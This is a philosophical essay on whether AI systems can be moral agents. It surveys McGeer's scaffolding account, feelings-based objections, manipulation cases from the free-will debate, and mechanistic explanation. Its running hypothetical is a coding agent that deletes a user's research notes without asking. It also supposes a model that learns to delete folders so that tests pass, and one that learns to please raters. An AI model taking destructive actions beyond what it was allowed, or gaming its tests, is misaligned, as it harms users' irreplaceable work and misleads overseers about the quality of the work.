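The idea owes much to P. F. Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). Strawson thought philosophers could learn what makes someone a responsible agent by looking at how people hold each other responsible. People do this through emotions such as gratitude, resentment, indignation, guilt and forgiveness, which he called reactive attitudes. He noted that we tend not to blame people whose ability to meet moral demands is damaged or undeveloped, such as young children. Yet parents don't wait for a child to become fully responsible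 before reacting to what she does. Strawson described raising a child as a compromise that shifts gradually from managing her towards treating her as one would an adult.

### Scaffolding

*Scaffolding Agency* (McGeer, 2018) explains how this treatment could help produce what it takes for granted. The explanation begins with a puzzle about blame. If the capacity to respond to moral reasons is like the fragility of a glass, it will sometimes fail to show, just as a glass can survive a fall by chance. But if only chance explains why a normally considerate person ignored a moral reason, she seems unlucky rather than blameworthy.

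McGeer answers that responding to moral reasons is a skill. Unlike a habit, which repeats itself, a skill is shaped by each earlier performance because, as the philosopher Gilbert Ryle put it, "the agent is still learning". Skills come in degrees and fade without practice, as a childhood language can. They also depend on feedback. A target shooter can get it by seeing where the shots land, but moral skill, like language, requires feedback from other people. This is because moral reasons are largely about how people ought to treat one another, which people have to keep working out together.

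Reactive attitudes provide the feedback. If you blame me for something, you are asking me to explain myself or admit that I ignored a reason I should have acted on. If I feel remorse and commit to doing better, you may forgive me, which makes me more confident that I can improve. Or I may be indignant because I think I did nothing wrong. We then argue about which reasons count, and the argument gives at least one of us a chance to learn.

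McGeer calls these reactive attitudes proleptic, meaning that they help create the capacity they presuppose. Telling someone "You could have done otherwise" is then partly a way of encouraging them. On this account, responsible agents need only "a susceptibility to the scaffolding power of reactive attitudes", provided that they experience those attitudes as moral address, a demand that someone is making of them.

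Brandenburg (2019), in *Inadequate Agency and Appropriate Anger*, separates reproach from blame. When we reproach someone, we tell them that what they did was objectionable and invite them to think about it. When we blame them, we also claim that the act showed ill will or disregard, which it can only have done if they could already respond well enough to the reasons they ignored. We can therefore reproach people who don't deserve blame.

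Brandenburg's main example comes from a Louis Theroux documentary about people with severe brain injuries. A man called Earl loses a video game and shouts abuse at his mother, who starts to cry. Theroux tells him he should apologise. "Why? She doesn't care," Earl says. Theroux looks pointedly at her, and Earl looks too, then goes over, says sorry and hugs her. On Brandenburg's reading, the reproach enabled Earl to respond to his mother's distress at that moment, though it may never give him the ability to notice distress unprompted. In a child, reproach can also develop that ability. Brandenburg concedes that Earl may only have wanted Theroux to like him.

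### Extending the idea to AI

These accounts suggest an argument about AI.

1. Moral agency consists in a sensitivity to moral criticism that practice builds up.
2. Some learned systems change in response to moral criticism.
3. Therefore some learned systems can be brought into moral agency.

An account that ties responsibility to changing in response to criticism has to say what kind of change counts. Brandenburg (2021) points out in *Consequentialism and the Responsibility of Children* that if it were enough for someone's behaviour to improve after being held to a norm, infants and animals would be responsible too. When someone shouts at a dog, the anger probably conveys only a threat. McGeer sets a stricter condition, that the criticism makes someone better at responding to moral reasons.

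Suppose the folder in the planned deletion held the user's research notes, and the user gives the session the lowest possible rating. If the developers train on such ratings, similar commands become less likely. But the user's disapproval reaches the network only as a small change to its weights. During this training, nobody accuses the model of wrongdoing or gives it a chance to reply. Similarly, a drug that made a thief lose interest in other people's property would improve his conduct without anyone confronting him about his thefts.

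Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, thinks this comparison overrates human beings. Suppose a man breaks a promise to help a friend move because he wants to watch the end of a match, and the friend resents it. The man already knew he should keep his promises. The resentment makes breaking them unpleasant, so he is less likely to do it again, but it doesn't give him a reason he lacked. In Gogoshin's view, people program one another in this way, and a robot that reliably followed moral rules could be as responsible as our practices require.

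If that is right, training resembles reproach more than it first seems to. But Earl apparently had not noticed that his mother was upset, and Theroux's reproach directed his attention to her distress, which gave him a reason to apologise. Gogoshin also distinguishes responsibility in this sense from the more demanding ability to act for moral reasons. Moral agency here means having that ability, which a robot could lack even if it followed every rule.

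Some training methods put criticism into words. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) describes how Constitutional AI uses written principles to generate critiques and revisions of a model's answers, which then guide its training. Because the model processes the critique as text, the revision can depend on the critique's content. This is closer to reproach than a bare rating is, although the lasting change still comes from a separate adjustment of the weights.

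### Correction that doesn't last

A conversation has the opposite limitation. The user can write, "Those were my research notes. You should have asked me first." The agent can explain what it was trying to do, apologise, look for a backup and ask before its next deletion. This looks much like the exchange McGeer describes, but it does not carry over to the next session, where the agent may delete a similar folder for the same reason.

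This is a serious shortcoming for McGeer, who is concerned with a skill that grows. Brandenburg's account is less demanding. Earl's apology counted even if he would need the same reproach the next day, so a correction that lasts for one conversation could still be a successful reproach. But Earl presumably cared about his mother already, and the reproach drew on that. It is less clear what a reproach could draw on in a coding agent.

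Developers can make a correction last by letting the agent keep notes between sessions. What the agent learns then depends on what it writes down. A note saying "Never use the delete command" would prevent the same mistake, but the agent might overwrite the next set of research notes instead. "Check with users before destroying work they can't replace" covers both cases. Developers could test whether the agent responds to the reason behind the correction by checking that it asks before overwriting the research notes but not before deleting a temporary folder it made a minute earlier.

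An apology would be much weaker evidence, since the agent might apologise just as sincerely for a command that an intruder had inserted. The agent also should not accept every complaint, because in McGeer's exchanges the accused is sometimes right. A model that apologises whenever a user is angry is responding to anger rather than to reasons.

Developers could give criticism a lasting effect on a model by training it on conversations in which it is criticized, rewarding it for accepting fair criticism and resisting unfair criticism. That would make the model more sensitive to criticism itself, which is what McGeer's account calls for. But the model might instead learn what pleases the people who score its answers. Brandenburg observes that a child, too, may first follow a rule out of prudence and only later for moral reasons. This is a problem for theories like McGeer's, because if such indirect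 progress counts, very young children may already qualify as responsible.

### What scaffolding presupposes

Even if moral agency can develop in this way, the process can't explain how a system comes to act in the first place, because reproach is a response to something the agent has already done. The learning that McGeer describes also involves trying things out, testing them and adjusting, which are also actions. According to Brandenburg, McGeer assumes that people need some moral agency, such as a basic ability to notice and respond to moral considerations, before anyone can really hold them responsible.

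Parents treat babies as agents from the beginning. They greet a baby's first smile as if the baby meant it, and eventually the baby does. The same treatment would not change a doll, because the baby has to contribute something. The first smile that is a reply rather than a reflex is already an action, even though moral agency is years away. Formosa and colleagues, who deny AI systems even basic agency, could therefore accept everything McGeer says about people and still hold that scaffolding has nothing to build on in a machine.

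The planned deletion must therefore qualify as an action, if it does, before the user complains about it. It might do so because of the agent's earlier learning, as Fred Dretske's theory would suggest, or because of the way its internal states caused the command. A moral education could affect whether the agent is to blame, but it wouldn't turn the deletion from a mere happening into an action. (How far even moral responsibility depends on a person's past is disputed. The philosopher Alfred Mele discusses "instant agents", who come into existence fully formed and have had no upbringing.)

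### Child machines and model raising

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing suggested building a machine like a child's mind and teaching it, instead of programming an adult mind. As Drechsler and Plump summarise it, he divided the problem into a "child programme" and an education. Rewards and punishments would be only part of the teaching, which would also include communication in symbols. The teacher might not fully understand what was going on inside the pupil.

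Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, apply a similar idea to language models. In their view, training a model to behave well only after it has learned to predict text leaves its values on the surface, where a clever prompt can get around them. They would rewrite the training text so that values and knowledge arrive together. Their proposal has five parts:

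- A single narrator, an "I", presents all the text. *Moby Dick*, for example, would begin with the narrator mentioning that he is reading it today.
- The narrator learns facts through experiences, such as hearing about forestry from a kind grandfather who also teaches him to care for the land.
- The narrator takes part in conversations as a pupil, friend or relative.
- The material runs from simple to complex, so definitions of honesty come well before ethical dilemmas in medicine or law.
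- The text reflects the chosen values from the first token.

Aydin and colleagues present this as an idea to consider and report no experiments. They suggest that existing models could do the rewriting. They think it makes no practical difference whether the result would be a person or a stable simulation of one, and they treat that question as philosophical.

Whether a model's output counts as an action matters for moral agency. Aydin and colleagues want the conversations to be scripts that the model learns to predict. When the grandfather corrects the narrator, nobody is responding to anything the model has done. The model learns what someone says when a grandfather corrects him. The scripts could still prepare it for real criticism later, as stories about naughty children do for young listeners, but they wouldn't be scaffolding in McGeer's sense.

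*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) turns part of the proposal into a procedure for training models. It adds first-person reflections to about 10% of the documents a model first learns from. These reflections apply a written set of values to the document's subject. Early results with small models suggest that such moral commentary helps them handle dangerous situations that their later training didn't cover. This is evidence that early values can generalise, but one would expect the same result whether a model had learned to respond to moral reasons or to continue text in the voice of a conscientious narrator. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes its aim as "installing" the desired behaviour, which is not how people usually describe bringing up a child.

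Drechsler and Plump want to add explicit ethical rules that a computer can check while a model develops and when it selects an action. So far they have written a small C program that compares possible actions, but they have not trained a model with it. Each rule has a priority. The program finds the highest priority at which two actions break different numbers of rules, and selects the action that breaks fewer at that priority. In one example, an attacker asks where somebody is. Telling the truth would break the rule about protecting life (priority 100) and lying would break the rule about truthfulness (priority 50), so the program selects the lie. If two actions break the same number of rules at every priority, the program reports that the choice is undecided.

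A person has to enter the fact that the truth would endanger someone, and Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that the program's decisions are only as good as the description it receives. To apply the program to the research notes, somebody would first have to recognise that deleting them wrongs the user, and moral education is largely about learning to recognise such things.

### Whether moral agents need feelings

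McGeer leaves open what psychology a responsible agent needs, but expects emotional sensitivity to be an important part of it. If a coding agent has no feelings, criticism may never affect it in the way responsibility requires.

Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that moral agency requires feelings. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one but has no conscious experience. A moral zombie would give to charity and betray its friends without ever feeling compassion or guilt. Véliz thinks algorithms are something like moral zombies in the tasks where they replace people.

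Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that the zombie has responded to her reason, because it has no idea what pain is like. Moral agents need not have felt every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. But they must have felt some pain and some pleasure, or nothing will matter to them, because "entities that do not feel cannot value".

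Véliz also considers the reply that a machine is a moral agent if it behaves like one, which includes changing its behaviour when people criticise or punish it. One answer is that such a machine would only be following substitutes for moral reasons. A rule against making people cry, for example, goes wrong when a child needs a vaccination. Programmers could add an exception, but there would always be another case they hadn't thought of. This argument works better against hand-written rules than against learned systems, which can handle many cases that nobody listed. Still, their training relies on substitutes too, such as user ratings.

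In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) imagines a team trying to build a robot that is a moral agent but has no experiences, and argues that the robot could have all four of the main capacities needed for moral agency.

- Action: the leading theories define beliefs, desires and intentions by what they represent or what they do, not by how they feel. People also drive without being conscious of every touch of the brake.
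- Moral concepts: the robot could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad and how pain affects what people do. It would lack only the knowledge of what pain feels like.
- Responsiveness to moral reasons: if the quickest way home would mean injuring a bystander, the robot could notice this, count it against that route and take another. It would choose differently if the facts were different.
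- Moral understanding: the robot could follow an explanation of why something is wrong, restate it in its own words and apply it to similar cases.

The driving example is weak support for unconscious action, since the driver is a conscious being who happens not to be paying attention to the brake. Semler's point about theories of belief and desire is better support. Semler also points out that people know it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though they can't imagine what being an octopus is like. This example about understanding has the same problem as the driving one, because those people have all felt pain themselves, and Véliz requires no more than that.

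Semler concedes that nothing we know of understands morality without being conscious, so the claim that something could is partly speculative. But Semler thinks opponents must explain what a small amount of feeling adds. Véliz answers that feeling makes the consequences of our actions matter to us, and that when we realise we might injure someone, we flinch because we remember what pain is like. Semler replies that people sometimes do the right thing without any feeling drawing them to it, and that an unconscious agent could still want others to be well.

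Véliz and Semler disagree mainly about whether such a want would amount to caring. Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he sees shows that a state can drive behaviour without making its object seem worthwhile. This helps Véliz, because the robot's "want" might be only a drive of this kind. But the man presumably has feelings like anyone else, so being able to feel is not enough to turn a drive into valuing something. Semler could say that the man lacks a judgement that radios are worth turning on, and that a robot could make such judgements about people's welfare.

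Even if Semler is right, this gives the argument from scaffolding only limited support. Semler expects resistance from theories that put emotion at the centre of responsibility, including Strawson's. McGeer's account belongs to the same tradition and concerns openness to resentment and forgiveness as well as to reasons. Anyone who combined Semler's view with McGeer's would have to explain how a being that feels nothing could experience blame as a demand on it, or drop the requirement that it does. A coding agent that failed to meet this requirement might still have minimal agency, as a cat does.

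### Asking about practices instead

In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, Behdadi and Munthe (2020) think the debate over whether machines can be moral agents has become unproductive. On what they call the standard view, moral agents need rationality, free will or autonomy, and consciousness. Functionalists require only behaviour that the standard view would treat as a sign of these. But the participants use "moral agency" in so many senses that they are often arguing about different things. Meanwhile, people have to decide how to deal with increasingly capable machines.

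Behdadi and Munthe would therefore ask how far machines should take part in practices, such as assigning responsibility, in which we normally assume that everyone involved is a moral agent. This would replace the questions of what moral agency requires and whether machines have it. The answer would depend on how valuable the machine's work is, whom it might harm and how its involvement would affect society. For very advanced machines, they suggest a comparison with how we revise our view of children as they grow up. They also foresee that a criterion strict enough to exclude all machines may exclude some human beings who should count, while one broad enough to include all of those people may let in machines that shouldn't.

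Under this approach, the questions after the research notes disappear would be who should compensate the user, whether the agent should have to record a reason for every deletion, and whether complaining to the agent does any good. A company could answer these questions without a theory of action. Véliz finds the approach unsatisfying because people ask whether AI systems are moral agents to find out who is answerable for the harm. If the systems aren't moral agents, some human being must be answerable, and treating the systems as moral agents could let their makers escape responsibility.

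Tollon argues in *Artificial Systems* that we ascribe agency rather than discover it in the world, and that when we ascribe it, we are interested in whether the agent is responsible. The philosophical question then becomes a practical one about how these systems should fit into our lives.

An obvious objection is that a practice can be useful even if it assumes something false about its participants. McGeer mentions the rats of Autun, which stood trial in sixteenth-century France for stealing grain. Their lawyer won without questioning whether rats were suitable defendants. Even if the trial had calmed the townspeople and prevented a riot, it would not have made the rats responsible for anything.

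Behdadi and Munthe can largely avoid this objection, because they recommend a change of subject and needn't claim that useful attributions are true. The objection is more of a problem for Tollon. McGeer contrasts being fashionable with being red. The people who set fashions can't all be wrong about what is fashionable, because their approval makes it fashionable, whereas everyone could be wrong about whether an object is red. Tollon's view makes agency look more like fashion. He also ties agency to responsibility, which leaves little room for agents that nobody holds responsible, such as the cat stalking a bird.

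Scaffolding lets our practices influence what someone is, but only if they can respond to it. Treating a child as responsible today may help make her responsible next year, but it doesn't change whether she knocked over the vase yesterday or somebody pushed her into it. Similarly, a company's policy on blaming its coding agent can't change how the research notes disappeared.

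## Whether being designed and trained rules out authorship

Suppose a coding agent had every capacity a moral agent needs, including the ability to see that deleting someone's research notes wrongs them. Its developers would still have built it and trained it to want what it wants. Some philosophers think this history would keep it from being the author of what it does in the sense that responsibility requires. Their argument comes from a debate about people whose values someone else has secretly changed.

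### Values that change overnight

In one of Alfred Mele's cases, Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, every day, and loves it. Beth is just as talented, but years of reflection have led her to value many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. When persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and erase any that compete with them. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it and, on reflection, approves of her new life. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous, meaning that she governs herself by values of her own, and that Beth is not. Since they now have the same values and reflect on them in the same way, he concludes that the difference lies in their past.

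De Marco and Cyr (2024) retell another pair of his cases, this one about blame, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*. Chuck, who has deliberately trained himself to be wholehearted about cruelty, kills a homeless man. Sally is exceptionally kind until psychologists give her Chuck's values while she sleeps. She wakes up surprised to find that she wants to kill her neighbour, sees that the desire fits her values, makes a plan and carries it out. Many people blame Chuck but not Sally.

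Harry Frankfurt would blame both. He held that if someone is wholeheartedly behind what he does, it makes no difference to his responsibility how he came to be that way. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, defends the opposite view with a condition about the agent's history. A person is not responsible for an action if all of the following are true:

- until recently, his values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing;
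- he was responsible for having those values;
- manipulators suddenly reversed them without his consent, which made the action attractive;
- his new values leave him unable to bring himself to do otherwise, or able to only because of other values that the manipulators gave him.

Sally meets all four conditions, but a newly trained coding agent does not, because it has never been responsible for any values that somebody could take away. Mele's condition therefore doesn't excuse the agent, and anyone who wants to use his cases against AI systems needs a further argument.

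### The zygote

Another of Mele's cases looks more like the design of a machine. Ernie lives in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She assembles the zygote that will become Ernie, knowing that he will deliberate rationally, decide that a certain deed is best and do it, which will bring about the event. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* compares Ernie with Bernie, who is exactly like him except that his zygote formed in the ordinary way. Many people think Ernie is less responsible than Bernie, or not responsible at all. But Diana didn't override Ernie's values or bypass his judgement, since he had neither when she made the zygote.

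The case is a problem for compatibilists, who think that people can be responsible even if determinism is true. If Ernie isn't responsible, and nothing relevant separates him from everyone else in his universe, then nobody there is responsible. De Marco and Cyr describe two kinds of reply. Compatibilists who take the hard line accept that the manipulated person is responsible, while those who take the soft line look for a relevant difference between him and other people. Mele excuses Sally, but he thinks compatibilists should take the hard line about Ernie.

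### Starting without a past

Mele's condition rules out a certain kind of past, but it doesn't require an agent to have a past. He leaves open whether an agent needs one because of instant agents, who come into existence with an adult's beliefs, values and abilities. One of them, Athena, appears by magic. Mele isn't sure she is possible, because on Davidson's view a being with no history would have no thoughts.

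Mele's "minutelings" avoid that difficulty. Scientists keep a cloned body unconscious for years, then give it a copy of a real person's psychology, including apparent memories. The resulting minuteling lives for at most a minute, perhaps long enough to make one serious moral decision. Its beliefs come from a real person's, so even Davidson could allow that it has beliefs. Mele doesn't know whether it would be responsible for its decision. If it would be, an agent can be responsible for the first thing it does.

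Children act intentionally for years before they are responsible for anything, so a child's first responsible action must come from a state of mind for which the child is not responsible. If responsibility for an action always required responsibility for some part of the mind that produced it, nobody could ever become responsible for an action.

Mele imagines a nice little boy, Mickey, who has only just begun to see himself as someone others can fairly praise or resent. Mickey does something kind for a playmate. Another boy, Mike, does the same thing, but only because manipulators replaced his rascally values with Mickey's during the night. Mele is strongly disinclined to hold Mike responsible for his kindness. The philosopher Michael McKenna objects that a child's first values are a matter of luck wherever they come from. Mele replies that if manipulators had instead given Mickey Mike's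 original values, it would seem unfair to blame Mickey for being unkind the next morning. Mickey had already learned from the consequences of his actions and changed some of his behaviour, so he had a little control over his values, though not enough to be responsible for them.

### Hakli and Mäkelä's argument

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä apply Mele's work to machines. Many sceptics name a capacity that robots lack, and engineers promise to add it. Hakli and Mäkelä grant, for the sake of argument, that engineers could add any such capacity, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect critically on values.

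1. An agent is morally responsible only if it is autonomous, at least to some degree.
2. An agent is not autonomous if it acts on values that something else gave it and that it cannot shed.
3. Engineers give a robot its basic values, and the robot cannot shed them.
4. Therefore robots are not morally responsible, whatever capacities they have.

"Autonomous" here has its philosophical meaning. Engineers call a robot autonomous if it can work without an operator, and Hakli and Mäkelä accept that some robots can.

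The case of Beth only partly supports the second premise, because Beth had her own values before the brainwashers arrived, while a new robot has no earlier values. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore turn to another of Mele's examples, in which a devil creates an agent with values that the agent can't shed. The devil doesn't bypass any existing capacities, but Mele still regards the values as compelled.

They defend the third premise against the objection that robots learn. A robot may learn to behave in ways its designers never predicted. But without some goal it would do nothing, so somebody has to program one, such as a reward to maximise. That goal guides everything the robot learns.

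An obvious objection is that genes and upbringing shape people just as thoroughly. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that whether an influence undermines autonomy depends on what kind of influence it is. However, they also follow Mele in saying that a compelled value need not come from an agent, which makes their answer hard to sustain. A baby is hungry and curious and likes company long before it has any control over its own mind, and it never entirely loses these drives. If these drives don't undermine a person's autonomy, it is unclear why a built-in goal must undermine a robot's.

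Hakli and Mäkelä might say that people can change their values. They describe a soldier's son who adopts his father's outlook and becomes a mercenary, then begins to doubt what he is doing and becomes a peace activist, and they ask whether we can even imagine a robot doing the same. But they have already granted that robots can adopt the values they think are best supported by reasons, and a robot that could do that could presumably drop some of its original values. They could reply that the robot's reflection would start from engineered values, just as Beth's reflection supports the life that the brainwashers chose for her. Yet the soldier's son also had to reflect with a mind that his genes and his father had shaped.

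### Gudmunsen's reply

In *Designing responsible agents* (2025), Gudmunsen argues that designed agents can be responsible on every mainstream theory of responsibility, although some theories make such agents harder to build. Gudmunsen's doctoral thesis, *Artificial Moral Agency* (2023), covers the theories in more detail.

Non-historical theories consider only how an agent works when it acts. Some require its actions to fit its deeper values, and others require it to respond to reasons in the right way. On these theories, a designed agent that met the requirements would be as responsible as anyone else, and so would Beth.

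Gudmunsen points out that several leading defenders of historical theories don't support Hakli and Mäkelä, although one would expect such theories to. The philosopher Derk Pereboom describes a man called Plum who decides to commit a murder. In one version, neuroscientists press a button just before Plum deliberates, which makes his reasoning selfish enough to lead to the murder. In another, they program him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly. John Martin Fischer, who holds a historical theory, excuses Plum in the first version but not in the second, because a person who has reasoned in a certain way all his life is using a mechanism of his own. On Fischer's view, an AI system's original design wouldn't excuse it either.

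Gudmunsen nevertheless thinks that Ernie isn't responsible, and proposes a history condition to explain why. It adapts an idea from Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias, who look for an action's causal source, the cause on which the action depends most reliably across similar circumstances. This is usually the agent's own decision, but the source of Ernie's deed is Diana. Hannah Tierney and David Glick replied with the example of a distracted driver who crashes at a pothole. The pothole might be the causal source of the crash, but the driver is still responsible. Gudmunsen therefore restricts the condition to sources that are other agents' actions. You are not autonomous in doing something if another agent's action is its causal source.

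De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, who is as sweet as Sally until an electromagnetic storm over her house changes her values in the same way. If we excuse Sally because murder was unthinkable to her the day before, we should probably excuse Natalie too. But Gudmunsen accepts that a storm leaves a person's autonomy intact.

By this condition, designed agents usually lack autonomy, because their designers would have made them differently if they had wanted different behaviour. Gudmunsen concludes that every artificial system that existed in 2023 lacks autonomy, as does any that developers produce by conventional machine learning. Gudmunsen proposes letting artificial agents evolve, so that their behaviour would not come from a designer's choices. The thesis therefore rejects Hakli and Mäkelä's claim that design always rules out responsibility, but it offers little support for the view that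 today's systems are responsible.

### A rule, a corpus and a reward

The word "designed" covers several ways a coding agent might have come to delete the research notes. A programmer might have written a rule into its software to delete any folder that nobody has opened for thirty days. The model might have picked up a habit of clearing out old folders from text by programmers who did so, without anyone at the developer choosing or noticing this. Or, during training, the developers might have rewarded it for deleting unused folders.

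The hand-written rule is closest to the zygote case, because somebody decided in advance what the agent would do. Unlike Ernie, who deliberates, the agent has nothing left to decide. *Manipulation cases in free will and moral responsibility, part 2* describes Marcela Herdova's view that Ernie has diminished responsibility, and may have none, because he is Diana's tool. One sign of being a tool is that somebody intentionally and covertly makes sure you act in a certain way, without your consent. Another is that they have an interest in your doing so. A program that follows a thirty-day rule is a very clear case of a tool.

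The habit from the corpus doesn't fit this description. No single author had much effect on the habit, and none intended it. The closest manipulation case is a third version of Pereboom's story, in which Plum grows up in a selfish society and absorbs its outlook. Natalie's storm is another possible comparison, since the storm had no purpose either.

Gudmunsen could answer that the developers are still the source, because they chose the text and would have trained the model differently if it hadn't served their purposes. This is plausible for abilities they test, such as writing code that works, but much less so for a habit they never noticed and would have done nothing to preserve. Hakli and Mäkelä could still call the habit compelled if the model can't shed it, since they don't require a manipulator. But they say learning makes no difference because a programmed goal guides it, which fits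 a robot that keeps learning better than a finished language model. The pretraining objective is part of the training software, and the finished model need not have the goal of predicting text, or tidy folders to serve that goal.

Deliberate feedback is more like manipulation. The developers choose what to reward, as Pereboom's neuroscientists choose how Plum will reason. Because this training comes after the model has absorbed other tendencies, it also resembles what happened to Mike, although a model's earlier tendencies may not amount to values. Feedback does work on the model's own attempts, whereas Mike did nothing to cause his change. But if the dean had turned Beth into a workaholic by secretly arranging for pleasant things to happen whenever she stayed late, that would still have been manipulation.

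Feedback can also have results the developers never wanted. Suppose they reward the model for passing tests, and it learns to delete folders that make tests fail. The deletions don't serve the developers' purposes, so by Herdova's signs the model is less of a tool than when it follows the thirty-day rule. Gudmunsen thinks intentions are irrelevant and would ask how strongly the deletions depend on what the developers did.

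Suppose the habit appears in 90 of 100 training runs that reward passing tests, but in only 5 of 100 that also penalise lost files. The choice of reward then makes a large difference to whether the model has the habit. But suppose also that a model with the habit deletes a folder in 98 of 100 projects where it has worked out that the folder blocks a test, and in only 1 of 100 where it has worked out that the folder doesn't. A particular deletion may then depend even more on the model's own assessment. Diana would have built a different zygote if she had foreseen that this one would decide against the deed, but the developers couldn't have made such an adjustment because they have never heard of the project.

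### Whether upbringing is different in kind

Parents also reward what they like, have a stake in the result, begin before a child can consent, and don't always explain what they are doing. Pereboom uses the similarity to argue that nobody is responsible if determinism is true. He starts with the Plum whom neuroscientists control with a button, then moves to the programmed Plum, the Plum raised in a selfish society, and the Plum living an ordinary life in a deterministic universe. He argues that no step makes a relevant difference. McKenna argues in the opposite direction. He says an open-minded person should start out unsure whether the ordinary Plum is responsible and, if no step makes a difference, should be equally unsure about the Plum whom the neuroscientists control.

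Gudmunsen thinks upbringing is different because a child's inherited drives and the accidents of life limit what anyone else can make of her. But Gudmunsen also thinks a person indoctrinated by a cult from birth would probably lack autonomy in much of what she does. So upbringing ranges from loose influence to something close to Diana's control, and training does too. A developer who rewards one precise opinion is more like the cult, while one who trains a model on the arguments of people who disagree is more like an ordinary school. The difference seems to be one of degree, though developers now usually have far more control over a model than parents have over a child.

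The soldier's son changed his life permanently, whereas a coding agent's change of mind usually doesn't outlast the conversation. That limitation matters to responsibility, but it concerns what the agent can do about its values now rather than where they came from, since a designed agent that could revise its own weights wouldn't have it.

### A manipulated person still acts

Even if Hakli and Mäkelä are right, an AI system may still deserve some kinds of blame. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, imagine a taxi driver, Travis, who cares only about profit. He runs over a man lying in a dark lane because stopping would take time and nobody is watching. A self-driving taxi with the same goal does the same thing for the same reason. If evil neuroscientists had made Travis ruthless, it might be unfair to punish him, but he would still be ruthless, and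 we could rightly disapprove of what he did. Altehenger and colleagues think the same is true of the taxi. This is a reply to Hakli and Mäkelä only if they meant to rule out this kind of disapproval as well as blame that would justify punishment.

The objection from design has even less bearing on whether an output is an action. When Sally kills her neighbour, nobody in the debate describes the killing as something that merely happened to her, and the question of whether to excuse her arises because she did it. Hakli and Mäkelä themselves say that robots can plan, decide and pursue goals. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) does raise a doubt about action, arguing that language models have no intentionality of their own, so their states are not really about anything. But that objection concerns what the models lack, so it would apply equally to one that had formed by chance.

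Some theories make action depend on history, because they hold that a state needs the right past to be a belief or a reason. Davidson's view has this consequence for Athena, and Dretske's has it for the thirty-day rule, since the reason for the rule belongs to the programmer. Neither theory treats the influence of another agent as the problem. For Dretske, a habit instilled by training could be a better candidate for action than a programmed rule, even if the developers chose every reward.

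If the developers deliberately gave the coding agent the values that led it to plan to delete the folder, they may deserve all the blame, but the agent still formed the plan and carried it out. The agent's values played no part in the case of the inserted command. Sally's case would be like that of the inserted command if the psychologists had left her values alone and moved her arm.

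## Whether a mechanistic explanation excludes action

In principle, engineers can explain every token a language model writes by working through the arithmetic on its weights and activations and checking which token the sampling code drew. The calculation includes no beliefs, desires or reasons. Some sceptics conclude that the output is only an event in a machine rather than an action, regardless of how the machine came to work that way.

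1. The arithmetic, together with the draw, completely explains each output.
2. An event with one complete explanation has no room for a second, independent one.
3. Therefore no reason explains why a model produces an output.
4. An event that no reason explains is not an action.
5. Therefore no output of a language model is an action.

Frankfurt would reject step 4, since he thought spiders act without having reasons. But a sceptic can apply the same argument to guidance. If the arithmetic explains every correction the system makes, the system itself seems to have nothing left to guide. Philosophers have mostly debated step 2, starting with human beings.

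### The man on the ladder

Malcolm (1968), in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, imagined a completed science of the nervous system that could explain and predict every human movement not caused by an outside force. Suppose the wind blows a man's hat onto a roof and he climbs a ladder to get it back. We would normally explain his climbing by what he wants. The completed science would explain it by the state of his nerves and the laws connecting such states with movements. Malcolm concluded that if this scientific explanation were true, the man would have climbed the ladder in exactly the same way even if he had not intended to get his hat, or to climb at all.

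In Malcolm's second example, a man turns a doorknob just as a hidden electric motor opens the door. Turning the knob has no effect, so the man does not open the door. If another hidden motor turns the knob, he doesn't turn the knob either, though he can still say that he moved his hand. But the completed science explains the motion of his hand without mentioning what he intended, so Malcolm thought that we could no longer say even that he moved his hand.

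The motor would have opened the door whatever the man had done, which is why he can't take credit for opening it. But whether his nervous system moved his hand depended on what he wanted, because wanting something else would have involved a different state of that system. In the deletion cases, the inserted command works like the motor, since it takes effect whatever is going on in the model. The network's arithmetic doesn't bypass the model in that way.

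This reply requires only that the man's intentions could not have been different unless something in his brain had also been different. Malcolm considered a version on which the man's intention is a state of his brain and dismissed it as meaningless, but the reply doesn't require the two to be identical.

Malcolm also argued that nobody can consistently assert that his imagined science is true of everyone. Asserting something is an intentional act, so anyone who asserted that there are no intentional acts would provide a counterexample. This argument doesn't show that the coding agent acts, because a person can deny that machines act without denying that she does. But if her only ground is that a machine's outputs have a complete mechanical explanation, she has to say why the same reasoning wouldn't apply to her brain. Malcolm ended the paper by admitting that he had not really proved that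 the two kinds of explanation exclude each other.

### Events with nobody in them

Even if intentions cause movements, agency may seem to vanish when we look at the world objectively, a worry the philosopher Thomas Nagel raised in 1986. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a causal account leaves only pushes and pulls "in which no one does anything". Adding desires and beliefs as causes doesn't help, because they are just more events. Nagel and others think we can understand agency only from the practical standpoint of someone deciding what to do.

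Many philosophers find this unsatisfying, because it doesn't explain how anyone controls movements that ordinary causes produce. It also gives us no way to tell whether a coding agent has a practical standpoint. Before deleting the folder, the agent might write "Should I ask the user first?", but a sceptic will treat that sentence as one more output.

David Velleman's 1992 version of the worry concerns motives. Suppose a man makes a cutting remark because he resents a friend's success. A desire and a belief caused the remark, as Davidson requires, yet the man may feel that his resentment produced it and that he took no part. People can seemingly disown any motive in this way, so Velleman argued that the motives behind a movement do not "add up to the agent's being involved". He looked for a motive that an agent could not disown, and proposed that the desire to act in accordance with reasons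 plays the agent's role.

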